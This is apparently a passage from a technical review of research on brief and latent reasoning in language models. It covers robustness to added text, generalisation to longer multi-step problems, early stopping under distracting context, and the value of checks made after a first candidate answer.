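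The plain facts are a fairer test because every model was given the same 30. The latent models still did worse, but the gap between CODI and Llama in the share of answers kept was much smaller, at 9 percentage points. CoLaR trailed its counterpart by 54 points, but it was also far less accurate to begin with.

Numbers in the added text especially harmed latent reasoning. In a separate test on CODI, the search lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 7.8% when it could use any tokens, but only to 26.0% when it had to avoid numbers. About 70% of the five-token texts it found for CODI contained numbers, compared with 1% for Llama. Chen and colleagues decoded CODI's vectors in one example and found that numbers from the added text had displaced parts of the calculation.

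Another experiment swapped the reasoning between original and altered questions. Qwen3-0.6B, which reasons in words, scored 32.3% on altered questions with the reasoning it wrote for them. With the reasoning it had written for the original questions, it scored 70.3%, almost the same as its usual 70.7%. CODI recovered much less, from 2.7% to 25.7%, so the added text must also have affected its answers in ways that the vectors from the original questions could not correct. Part of Qwen's recovery may be copying, however, because written reasoning often already states the answer.

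## What happens when a problem needs more steps than those in training?

Models can solve problems with more steps than any they trained on, but only if training taught them a step they can repeat. In controlled experiments, some models trained on two-step problems failed almost completely at three steps, while others trained on at most four steps solved problems with eleven. This matters for brief reasoning because one way to shorten a trace is to merge several steps into one.

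The experiments in this section use artificial problems or selected training sets, so the researchers know how the test problems differ from the training problems.

### Models that learned a fixed routine

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles with two operations. Shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Rotate moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. The prompt gives a string and a list of operations, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

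A later version of the paper repeats most of the tests with two large models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning them on the same kind of puzzle. The cells show the percentage of responses in which both the working and the answer were right.

| Test puzzles | Small models | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.01 |
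| Three or five letters instead of four | 0 | – | – |
| One step instead of two | – | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps instead of two | – | 0 | 0.3 |
| Prompt with 5% noise | – | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Prompt with 30% noise | – | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The small models also failed on puzzles that took a number of steps not seen in training. When the training data mixed puzzles of different lengths, a larger share of one-step puzzles raised one-step accuracy but lowered two-step accuracy.

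The wrong answers suggest that the models had learned a routine. A model trained only on Shift followed by Rotate was told to shift HUSP twice. It wrote the correct intermediate string, UHFC, but then rotated it instead of shifting it again. Another model, trained only on four-letter strings, gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter puzzle. A third, which had always shifted twice in training, was asked to shift AABD once. It wrote eight letters of working instead of four and answered AABD, the result of two 13-place shifts. Zhao and colleagues describe this as padding the trace to the length seen in training.

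"Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage? A Data Distribution Lens" concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and is "a brittle mirage" beyond them. However, some of the training sets could be fitted without learning anything more general. If every example uses a shift and then a rotation, the rule "always shift, then rotate" fits the data as well as "do what the prompt lists". The test on a new combination of operations is stronger evidence, because those models had trained on three of the four possible pairs and still failed on the fourth. Even so, further training that included a tiny share of the missing puzzles (about 0.015%) fixed the failure, so the models probably had most of the ability already.

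Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support. It states that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how different the training and test problems are, from 0 to 1. If all the training puzzles have two steps and all the test puzzles have three, the two sets don't overlap and Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, although the error can never exceed B. The theorem is therefore compatible with anything from complete failure to perfect success on longer problems.

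The results for large models answer the objection that the original models were too small, but they are open to another. The fine-tuning took 24,000 updates of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples of one narrow puzzle. That much repetition could easily replace a model's general ability to follow instructions with a fixed two-step habit. The score of zero on one-step puzzles supports this explanation, since one step is less work than the two that the models performed perfectly. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that artificial puzzles may not capture the variety of natural language.

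### Learning to repeat a step from rewards alone

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, got a much more encouraging result with reinforcement learning. Their puzzle contains two separate chains, such as A→B→C→D and W→X→Y→Z, with the links listed in arbitrary order. Given a starting point, the model must name the last point on the same chain. It writes one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, regardless of which steps the model wrote or how many.

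They prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all such puzzles without written steps. With written steps, many procedures work, including wandering back and forth along the right chain for a very long time, but training led the model to the most efficient one, moving one link forward each time.

Solving puzzles with more steps than those in training depends on having enough easy puzzles in the training data. Let n be the length of the chains and c the share of training puzzles that start within a small, fixed number of links from the end. After a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), each step the model takes moves forward with probability at least 1 − ε, even on these longer puzzles. If every training puzzle instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model barely changes for a training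 time that grows exponentially with n.

Long puzzles give an untrained model almost no usable feedback. Suppose the model has a 10% chance at each step of jumping to a random place. It always finishes correctly if it never jumps, and is equally likely to finish at either end if it does. On a three-step puzzle, it avoids jumping 73% of the time and gets the right answer 86% of the time. On a fifty-step puzzle, it avoids jumping only 0.5% of the time and is right 50.3% of the time, so its reward is nearly random. The model learns from short puzzles that moving forward is rewarded, and the same rule then solves the long ones.

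The proof covers a simplified one-layer model that starts with a slight preference for moving forward. In an experiment without most of these simplifications, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 12-point chains with puzzles that needed at most four steps. The model solved every test puzzle, including those that needed up to 11 steps, by following the chain link by link.

They also trained two ordinary language models on systems of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1. The test problems required following a sequence of 14 dependencies.

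| Dependencies in training problems | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6 | 98.6 |

Models trained only on the hardest problems learned almost nothing, scoring close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Training on problems with up to 9 dependencies worked far better, even though the test problems were longer than any in that training set.

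The benefit came from the easy problems, not from variety alone. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen on three levels of difficulty. It scored 96.8% when the levels ranged from easy to hard and 52.9% when all three were hard. Training only on very easy problems also failed in this setting, so the models seem to need a range of difficulties.

### How far written steps carry

Supervised training on worked solutions can also produce this kind of generalisation. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on puzzles with five operations: reversing a string, rotating it, swapping its symbols in fixed pairs, doubling every symbol, and removing repeated neighbours. One version learned to write the result of each operation, and another learned to give only the final answer.

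| Steps in training puzzles | Writes steps? | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 7 steps (%) | 9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

The training sets all contained about 5,000 individual steps, so the models trained on longer puzzles did not see more steps in total. The comparison with answer-only training is less fair, because the models trained only on answers saw one result per puzzle instead of one per step.

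Accuracy still fell faster than the number of steps alone would explain. If each step were equally reliable in short and long puzzles, a model that solves 99.3% of three-step puzzles should solve about 98% of nine-step ones, since 0.993³ is 0.98. The model solved 79.3% of them, so individual steps must have become less reliable. Doubling may be one cause, because longer puzzles can double a string several times, leaving the model much more text to copy.

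Qwen3-4B went from three steps in training to five in testing with 95.7% accuracy, while the larger Qwen3-14B could not go from two to three in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The smaller model trained on 1,666 puzzles instead of about 3 million examples, practised a wider range of operations and had a worked example in its prompt. Any of these differences could explain the results, and neither study isolates their effects.

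Liang and colleagues also tested models on real word problems. They trained the models on 30,000 worked solutions chosen to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, then tested the models on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-3B scored between 78.6% and 79.5%, compared with 79.2% after training on a random selection. Llama2-7B lost the most, 2.6 points, when the number of steps differed.

This is a fairly weak test of longer reasoning. The training examples came from a closely related dataset, and Qwen already scored 64.4% before this training. The selection also favoured solutions with far more or far fewer steps than GSM8K's average, so some training solutions may have been longer than the test problems required.

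### When longer traces lose to direct answers

Written steps don't always help on longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to judge whether statements in formal logic are true. One version wrote a proof before answering, and the other answered at once. They trained both on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

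They describe each family of statements by its breadth (the number of different statements of a given size) and its depth (the number of steps in a proof). The title compares broad, shallow tasks to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette. The pigeonhole family in the table consists of variations on the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole.

| Family | Structure | Direct answer (%) | With proof (%) | Proofs that never reached an answer (%) |
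|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logical statements | Broad, shallow | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| "If … then" only | Broad, shallow | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| Is this item in the list? | Narrow | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole | Narrow, deep | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

Much of the loss on pigeonhole statements came from unfinished proofs. About half of the proofs reached no answer. Of those that finished, roughly 72% led to the right answer, still below the direct model's 83.4%.

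The tests contain unequal numbers of true and false statements, which distorts these scores. A model that always answered "false" would score about 87% on the pigeonhole tests. When Tong and colleagues gave true and false statements equal weight, the direct model scored 90.5% and the proof-writing model at most 59.4%, so direct answers were still better there. On the "if … then" family, the same correction reduced the advantage of writing proofs from 42 points to between 7 and 11.

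Their explanation is that a broad task discourages shortcuts, because a shortcut learned on some statements is likely to fail on others, while a deep task produces long traces that models handle badly. However, the models copied formal proofs from a search program, and a model that develops its own traces through reinforcement learning might find shorter ones.

### Writing every step or fusing them

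The way a trace is shortened matters when problems get longer, as a worked example shows. Applying five operations to the string AABC, in the order Rotate, Swap, Rotate, Reverse, Swap, gives AACB. Swap exchanges A with B and C with D. Adding Rotate as a sixth operation changes the answer to ACBA.

| Format | Trace for five steps | What the model must compute in one go for the sixth |
|---|---|---|
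| Every step | ABCA, BADB, ADBB, BBDA, AACB | Rotate: AACB → ACBA |
| Steps fused in pairs | BADB, BBDA, AACB | Swap and Rotate: BBDA → ACBA |
| Answer only | AACB | All six operations: AABC → ACBA |

When a model writes out every step, the extra operation needs only one more line of a kind seen in training. In the fused format, a model that keeps to three lines has to combine Swap and Rotate in one line, which it can do reliably only if it was trained on that pair. It could instead write a fourth line for Rotate alone, but only if it has learned that the number of lines can change.

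Models also need more training examples to learn fused steps. With Liang and colleagues' five operations, 1,000 five-step puzzles contain 5,000 single steps, or about 1,000 examples of each operation. If a trace fuses the first four steps into two pairs, the same puzzles contain 2,000 pairs across 25 possible combinations, or about 80 examples of each. This agrees with the earlier finding in *Zipping the Thought* that models needed more training examples when their steps were coarser. A strong model may still manage two operations in one line, just as the minimum number of tokens for a problem differs between models.

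Liang and colleagues show theoretically that the error on a long problem is at most the sum of the errors on its individual steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. This bound is useful only if the individual steps are familiar, because it rises as they differ more from those in training.

In an experiment that comes close to testing brevity itself, they removed the list of remaining operations and the current input from each line of the trace. A model could presumably still work these out from the prompt and the previous line. Their training puzzles had one, three or five steps.

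| Steps in test puzzle | Full record (%) | Reduced record (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 91.6 | 89.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 85.4 | 67.6 | 17.8 |

Shortening the record hurt performance slightly on puzzles as long as those in training and much more on longer ones. From three steps to seven, performance fell 16.5 points more with the shorter record than with the full one. But the researchers removed information that was particularly useful for keeping track of the puzzle, so cutting the same amount of filler might have done no harm.

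Tong and colleagues also shortened traces directly, in a simpler task where a one-layer model decides whether one symbol leads to another on the same chain. The full trace listed every symbol on the chain, while the short one stopped at the symbol in question. Both contained enough information to answer, but the model did substantially worse with the short trace on pairs that were further apart than those in training. Full traces have the same number of symbols in testing as in training, and this model ignores their order, so the full trace for a distant pair resembles the training traces. Stopping early removes that similarity, so the full trace's advantage may have come from its constant format rather than from extra reasoning.

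These two experiments changed the traces of small or narrowly trained models. None of the four studies compared an ordinary reasoning model with a version trained to be brief, so the following predictions about such models are inferences. Shortening the wording of each step should do little harm on longer problems if every intermediate result is kept, but merging or dropping intermediate results should do more harm as the number of steps grows. Apriel-Reasoner's brevity seems to be the safer kind, because it mostly shortened its steps instead of skipping them.

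Training every answer towards the same length could also be risky, because Zhao and colleagues' models reproduced the trace length they were trained on. However, those models were trained on only one length, and a method such as L1, which varies the requested length, may avoid the problem.

In Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments, models learned from easy problems the step they later used to solve hard ones. But under a length penalty, a model can also most readily learn to skip steps on easy problems, because it can often reach the right answer without them.

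## Can surrounding text make a model stop reasoning too early?

Unrelated text around a problem usually makes a reasoning model stop sooner, mainly because it checks less after finding a first answer. Accuracy often falls too, but the shorter reasoning seems to explain only part of that loss. When several problems share one prompt, models trained to be brief have lost less accuracy than versions that reason longer.

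### One problem in four settings

Rodionov and colleagues gave five models the same problems in four settings: alone, paired with a second problem in one prompt, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, and as the second question in a conversation that began with an unrelated one. The "Alone" column shows accuracy in per cent, with average reasoning tokens per problem in brackets. The other columns show the change from these figures, in percentage points for accuracy and in per cent for tokens.

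| Benchmark and model | Alone | Paired | After long text | Later turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IMOAnswerBench** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 (28,771) | −12.1 (−30%) | −6.7 (−43%) | −7.5 (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 (9,240) | −19.9 (−39%) | −5.7 (−32%) | −1.7 (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 (24,180) | −9.8 (−28%) | −9.8 (−51%) | −4.5 (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 (23,090) | −15.8 (−41%) | −2.5 (−14%) | −0.3 (−6%) |
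| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 (29,615) | −9.8 (−34%) | −4.0 (−21%) | −2.0 (+3%) |
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 (12,364) | −1.5 (−41%) | −3.0 (−44%) | −1.3 (−62%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 (3,638) | −4.3 (−39%) | −1.5 (−44%) | −5.6 (−63%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 (10,762) | −14.3 (−31%) | −20.7 (−66%) | −5.8 (−58%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6 (12,927) | −0.2 (−39%) | 0.0 (−16%) | −0.9 (−74%) |
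| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 (11,121) | −10.9 (−31%) | −3.6 (−31%) | −8.4 (−58%) |

In 29 of 30 comparisons, reasoning traces were shorter with surrounding text than with the problem alone. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote slightly more on olympiad problems when they came later in a conversation. Truncation doesn't explain the shorter traces, because the models could use up to 80,000 reasoning tokens and almost always finished.

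Accuracy changed by much more varied amounts than token use did. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens after the long text, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer tokens in a later turn, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Gemini had probably been using many more tokens than it needed on these questions.

The subject of the added text made little difference. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, the two models they tested wrote slightly less, with about the same accuracy. The amount of text mattered more. A few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 18%, and much longer inserts shortened it by about half. The effect extended to programming. When a LiveCodeBench task came later in a conversation, the same model wrote 6,222 tokens instead of 22,837, and its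 accuracy fell from 87% to 81%.

### What the models leave out

Long text in the prompt mostly shortens the end of the reasoning trace, where the model checks its answer. Rodionov and colleagues compared the parts of each MATH-500 trace before and after the first candidate answer. With long text in the prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less before that answer and 36% less after it, while Gemma 4 31B wrote 3% less before and 54% less after.

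The added text could make a model stop sooner, or it could lead to a different line of reasoning that needs less checking. To separate these possibilities, the researchers took traces that Qwen3-32B had written with irrelevant material in the prompt, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. They changed only the prompt and kept the preceding reasoning the same. Reasoning ended within the new tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, 26% with 128 tokens of irrelevant text and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce a check also became rarer, with "Wait" falling from 11% of continuations to 5%.

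This test may be biased because the traces had originally ended at that point with irrelevant material in the prompt, so they may have been more likely to end there again under the same conditions. However, the effect also appeared in traces that models had written when given only the problem. Qwen3.5-27B ended 12.2% of those traces when the problem stood alone, 18.8% when the problem came later in a conversation and 28.8% when the conversation was longer.

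Gemma's results are less consistent. An earlier conversation raised its rate from 35.0% to 56.8%, but long text left it nearly unchanged at 35.5%. Long text still shortened Gemma's traces, so its effect presumably came before the last 64 tokens.

Overconfidence might explain the early stopping. Rodionov and colleagues interrupted nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B rate its confidence in words. On the same traces, it chose the top rating, "Almost certain", 62.0% of the time with the problem alone and 90.4% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. But it nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, so the change in stated confidence was small. With numerical ratings, the gap shrank to 85.9% against 90.4%. The text might also affect confidence and stopping independently.

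The models seem to have understood the task. Qwen3-32B's traces contained only brief remarks about Shakespeare, such as a question about whether a mathematics problem came from *Coriolanus*, before returning to the problem.

### Which models and problems are affected?

The effect is strongest in models that reason at length. Long text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's MATH-500 responses by 53% in thinking mode but only 19% in non-thinking mode. Rodionov and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo-3-7B from several stages of training. The version fine-tuned on reasoning traces wrote 29% fewer tokens after long text, and the final reasoning model wrote 22% fewer. The ordinary instruction-following version, whose responses averaged 925 tokens, wrote 26% more. A likely reason is that short responses contain little checking to leave out.

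When Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b each made 50 attempts at 30 olympiad problems, with and without the long text, nearly all the lost accuracy was on the medium and hard problems. Checking can only improve a score when the first answer is wrong, which happens less often on easy problems. The evidence about where traces shrink comes from MATH-500, where strong models are usually right the first time, so much of the checking they dropped there was probably unnecessary.

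### Does the shorter reasoning cause the errors?

Shorter reasoning does not fully explain the accuracy losses, because settings that shortened traces by similar amounts lowered accuracy by different amounts. On average across the five models on IMOAnswerBench, pairing two problems shortened the reasoning by 34% and lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, while long text shortened it by 32% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b used 17% fewer tokens after long text than in a later turn and scored 15 points lower.

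Reasoning length still seems to matter on the olympiad problems. When the paired problems are excluded, the settings that shortened reasoning most also reduced accuracy most, with a correlation of 0.92 across the ten combinations of model and setting. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation was only 0.38. Even the 0.92 correlation doesn't show that brevity caused the errors, because a stronger distraction could both shorten the reasoning and make it worse.

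To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning traces from olympiad problems where the long text had come first. They added "Wait, let's check everything again" to force extra checks, then let the model continue with or without the long text in the prompt.

| Model | Original trace | Extra check, text kept | Extra check, text removed | Problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 (6,252) | 68.3 (8,058) | 71.8 (10,301) | 72.7 (9,240) |
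| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8 (16,415) | 68.5 (18,191) | 69.3 (19,865) | 74.5 (28,771) |

The extra checks helped less when the text was present. This suggests that distraction lowers the quality of reasoning as well as its length, but the checks were also only about half as long, which alone could explain the smaller benefit. The differences were also small, 14 problems out of 400 for Gemma and 3 for Qwen.

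With the text removed, an extra check recovered most of Gemma's lost accuracy but less than a quarter of Qwen's. Qwen may have needed still more tokens, or its reasoning may have already followed wrong approaches that a final check couldn't correct.

Fine-tuning provides better evidence that accuracy depends on more than the length of the reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues trained an Olmo reasoning model further on a tenth of its original examples, with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text or conversation added to about three quarters of them. They then tested it on MATH-500 after 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. Before this training, the conversation cut the model's reasoning by 40% and its accuracy by 5.4 points. Afterwards, it cut the reasoning by only 9%, but accuracy still fell by 6.3 points. The model had learned to keep reasoning for longer, but this did not prevent the errors,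 possibly because it had learned to write text that looks like checking without checking effectively.

Prompting did even less to restore reasoning length. A prompt asking for maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b write about 14% more both with and without the long text, so the text still halved the length of its reasoning. With the text present, accuracy under this prompt rose by 2.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.9 for Gemma, and fell by 2.2 for gpt-oss-120b. All three changes could be noise.

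Accuracy can also fall as traces get longer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting material to 11 benchmarks. Models used more reasoning tokens and became less accurate as the material more closely resembled the question. They may examine material that looks relevant but easily dismiss unrelated text such as Shakespeare.

Unrelated material also lowered scores in their tests. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.2% to 75.3% with a random document and to 65.9% with an unrelated chat history. Rodionov and colleagues found the opposite order for the same model, with long text doing more harm than an earlier conversation.

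### Several problems in one prompt

Adding a second question shortens reasoning even when that question is trivial. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) added "1+1=?" after a mathematics problem, and reasoning on the main problem became 43% and 49% shorter in two models. A hard second question had about the same effect. An instruction to be concise shortened the reasoning by only about 24%, and an added statement shortened it by 9% to 15%.

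Their results also show that a model can reason briefly without losing accuracy. With two MATH-500 problems in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 2,383 tokens per problem and scored 66.2%. Deng and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct solutions from three-question prompts. Given one problem at a time, the fine-tuned model used 1,720 tokens and scored 92.4%, slightly above the original model's 91.6%. Its checking also shrank the most, by 72% after the first correct answer and 38% before it. So something other than brevity must have lowered the score in the shared prompt.

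Missing answers may account for many of the errors when a prompt contains several problems. While collecting training data, Deng and colleagues sampled about 24,000 responses to three-question prompts, which should contain 72,000 solutions. Their program extracted about 51,000, of which 84.9% were correct. The correct solutions were therefore about 60% of those requested, close to the 60.8% that the model scored on MATH-500 with three problems per prompt. The questions were different, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the model often skipped questions or wrote answers that the program couldn't separate.

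Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) give another reason to suspect this in *REST*. They told models to answer the questions one by one and mark each answer, and the same 7B model scored 89.1% on GSM8K with 3 to 12 problems per prompt. In Deng and colleagues' test, it scored 55.8% with just two.

However, accuracy fell when prompts combined harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.7% on AIME 2024 with one problem per prompt but averaged 52.5% with two to five. It most often failed by skipping questions or reasoning incorrectly, while smaller models more often looped or ran out of tokens. Raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 made little difference.

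By contrast, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Under Constraint* that batches of 15 questions cut reasoning by 76% without lowering average accuracy. This result deserves little weight because they used only 100 questions per dataset, many of them easy, and their token counts for two unrelated models are suspiciously similar.

#### Does earlier reasoning draw attention away?

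Golikov and colleagues, whose scrambled-text tests are described earlier, propose a different explanation for why accuracy drops when problems share a prompt. They gave models several unrelated AIME problems, scored only the last one and allowed 128,000 tokens. All five open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as more problems came before the scored one. The closed models lost less accuracy, but the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four.

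Golikov and colleagues attribute this to "intra-query attention dilution". When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism assigns a weight to each earlier token. The weights add up to 1, so any attention to earlier problems leaves less for the current one. They measured these weights in some of the open models during the fourth problem of a prompt. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of the attention went to the three earlier problems and their solutions. Up to 32.9% went to the system prompt, where models commonly place attention that isn't needed elsewhere. As a remedy, they suggest designing models that clear their earlier working before starting a new step.

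These measurements don't show that the attention caused the errors. If the four solutions were about equally long, the earlier three made up at least three quarters of the preceding text, so a share of 10% to 16.5% means that they received little attention for their length. In a separate test on simple arithmetic with distracting numbers, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended more to the distracting text when it answered wrongly. That is consistent with the attention causing the errors, but a model's attention to distracting text could also rise because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

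Attention dilution seems to be at most part of the cause. In Rodionov and colleagues' paired olympiad problems, accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points even on the first problem, when there was no earlier reasoning to attend to. It fell further on the second problem for three of the four models with separate scores, so earlier reasoning may also have contributed.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lowered performance by 13.9% to 85% even when models could retrieve everything relevant. Rodionov and colleagues note that performance fell even when the models could attend only to the relevant tokens. Longer inputs can therefore hurt performance without drawing the model's attention to irrelevant text.

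#### Models trained to be brief

Pan and colleagues also tested brief reasoners on these shared prompts. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. L1-Max is a brief version of DeepScaleR, and Efficient-R1-7B is a brief version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | One problem (%) | Several problems (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 63.7 | 37.1 | 26.7 |
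| L1-Max-1.5B | 57.6 | 46.0 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Efficient-R1-7B | 69.1 | 48.8 | 20.2 |

The excess drops are about −15 and −8 points, so the brief versions were more robust. They also had higher accuracy when given several problems at once, so their smaller drops can't be explained only by a lower starting point. Long reasoners probably lost more because they often use too many tokens on the first problem, then loop or run out before they finish the rest.

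A single problem after long irrelevant text doesn't create that competition for tokens, so the advantage may not carry over. A model that reasons briefly would have less checking to drop, but also fewer tokens to spare if it stopped early.

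## Which failures recur across benchmarks?

Six failures occur on many different benchmarks, and there is good evidence that brevity causes two of them. Leaving out checks slightly lowers accuracy on familiar mathematics, and merging or dropping steps can lower it more. For the other four, either something else is a more likely cause or nobody has properly tested whether brevity causes them.

| Failure | Where researchers have measured it | Does brevity cause it? |
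|---|---|---|
| No answer before the limit | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME, programming tasks | A tight limit does, but trained brevity helps models finish |
| Stopping at the first candidate answer | Mathematics benchmarks, GPQA Diamond | Yes, with a small loss on familiar mathematics |
| Accepting a false or missing premise | Altered GSM8K, MATH and olympiad problems, FaithEval | Not shown, and long reasoners often do worse |
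| Skipping or fusing steps | GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, AIME, string puzzles | Yes, in small or narrowly trained models |
| Following a misleading cue | GSM8K, competition mathematics, science and logic problems | Not shown for reasoning in words |
| Writing at length in the wrong place | GPQA Diamond, WinoGrande, LiveCodeBench, mazes | No, but some ways of teaching brevity do |

The first failure comes from truncation, which cost Qwen3-4B far more accuracy than learning to use a similar number of tokens.

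### What do checks after the first answer add?

Much of the argument for shorter traces is that models keep writing after they have solved the problem. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of each trace came after the correct answer first appeared. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average was 35% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39% to 43% for three other models. Qwen3-32B wrote 53% of its reasoning after that point on MATH-500, but 26% on AIME 2025.

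These tokens look wasted only to someone who knows the correct answer. The model doesn't have that answer to check against, so it can only stop at its first candidate answer, which may be wrong.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy reasoning models gain by continuing after their first candidate answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models and used a language model to find every candidate answer in them. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

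Over 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The second figure understates how useful checking is, because one trace can contain many checks. Suppose 100 traces contain five checks each, and 20 of the traces start with a wrong answer. If checking corrects five of those answers, accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, even though only 1% of the 500 checks corrected anything.

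Cheng and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to stop at the correct answer. Their method, LC-R1, deletes whatever follows that answer in each sampled trace and rewards shorter correct traces. It also penalises the model for ending its reasoning before the answer appears. The trained model lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on the five mathematics benchmarks, about as much as checking had added in Kang and colleagues' tests. But it used 59% fewer tokens on MATH-500. Dropping checks alone probably wouldn't save that many, so shorter reasoning before the answer may account for part of the loss.

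Checks should matter more on unfamiliar problems, where the first answer is wrong more often. Let a be the accuracy of first answers, r the share of wrong first answers that checking corrects, and h the share of right ones that it spoils. Checking then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − ah

If checking corrects 20% of wrong first answers and spoils 1% of right ones, it adds 0.05 points of accuracy when 95% of first answers are right and 7.4 points when 60% are. If a distribution shift lowered first-answer accuracy from 95% to 60%, a model that skipped its checks would therefore lose about 7 points more than one that kept them, even if both gave the same first answers. This assumes that checking works equally well on both kinds of problem, which these studies don't establish.

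Checks in the training data also seem to improve a model's first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces cut at the first through the sixth candidate answer, with 28 million tokens in each training set. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Removing the checks from training traces may therefore weaken the model's reasoning before its first answer. The effect might be smaller with ordinary traces, because the experiment used only traces that stated the correct answer more than six times.

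*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that most of the checks models make on their own reasoning are shallow, and that eliciting richer reflection fixed 69.3% of cases where a model had failed to correct itself. Some of those cases would probably have been fixed by any second attempt, but the result suggests that a short, careful check could replace several superficial ones.

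### Do expressions of doubt help a model recover?

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested what models do when something goes wrong in the middle of a trace. They used nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 600 competition problems that all nine had solved, along with 231 science and 326 logic problems. They altered each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, in one of seven ways:

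- a correct next step from another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the start of a line of reasoning about something else

The same model then continued the altered trace eight times. It counted as having recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

Most models recovered from nearly every change. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model did worst. Immediately after a change, the models expressed much more doubt, using phrases such as "Wait, hold on", but their doubt returned to its usual level within about five sentences.

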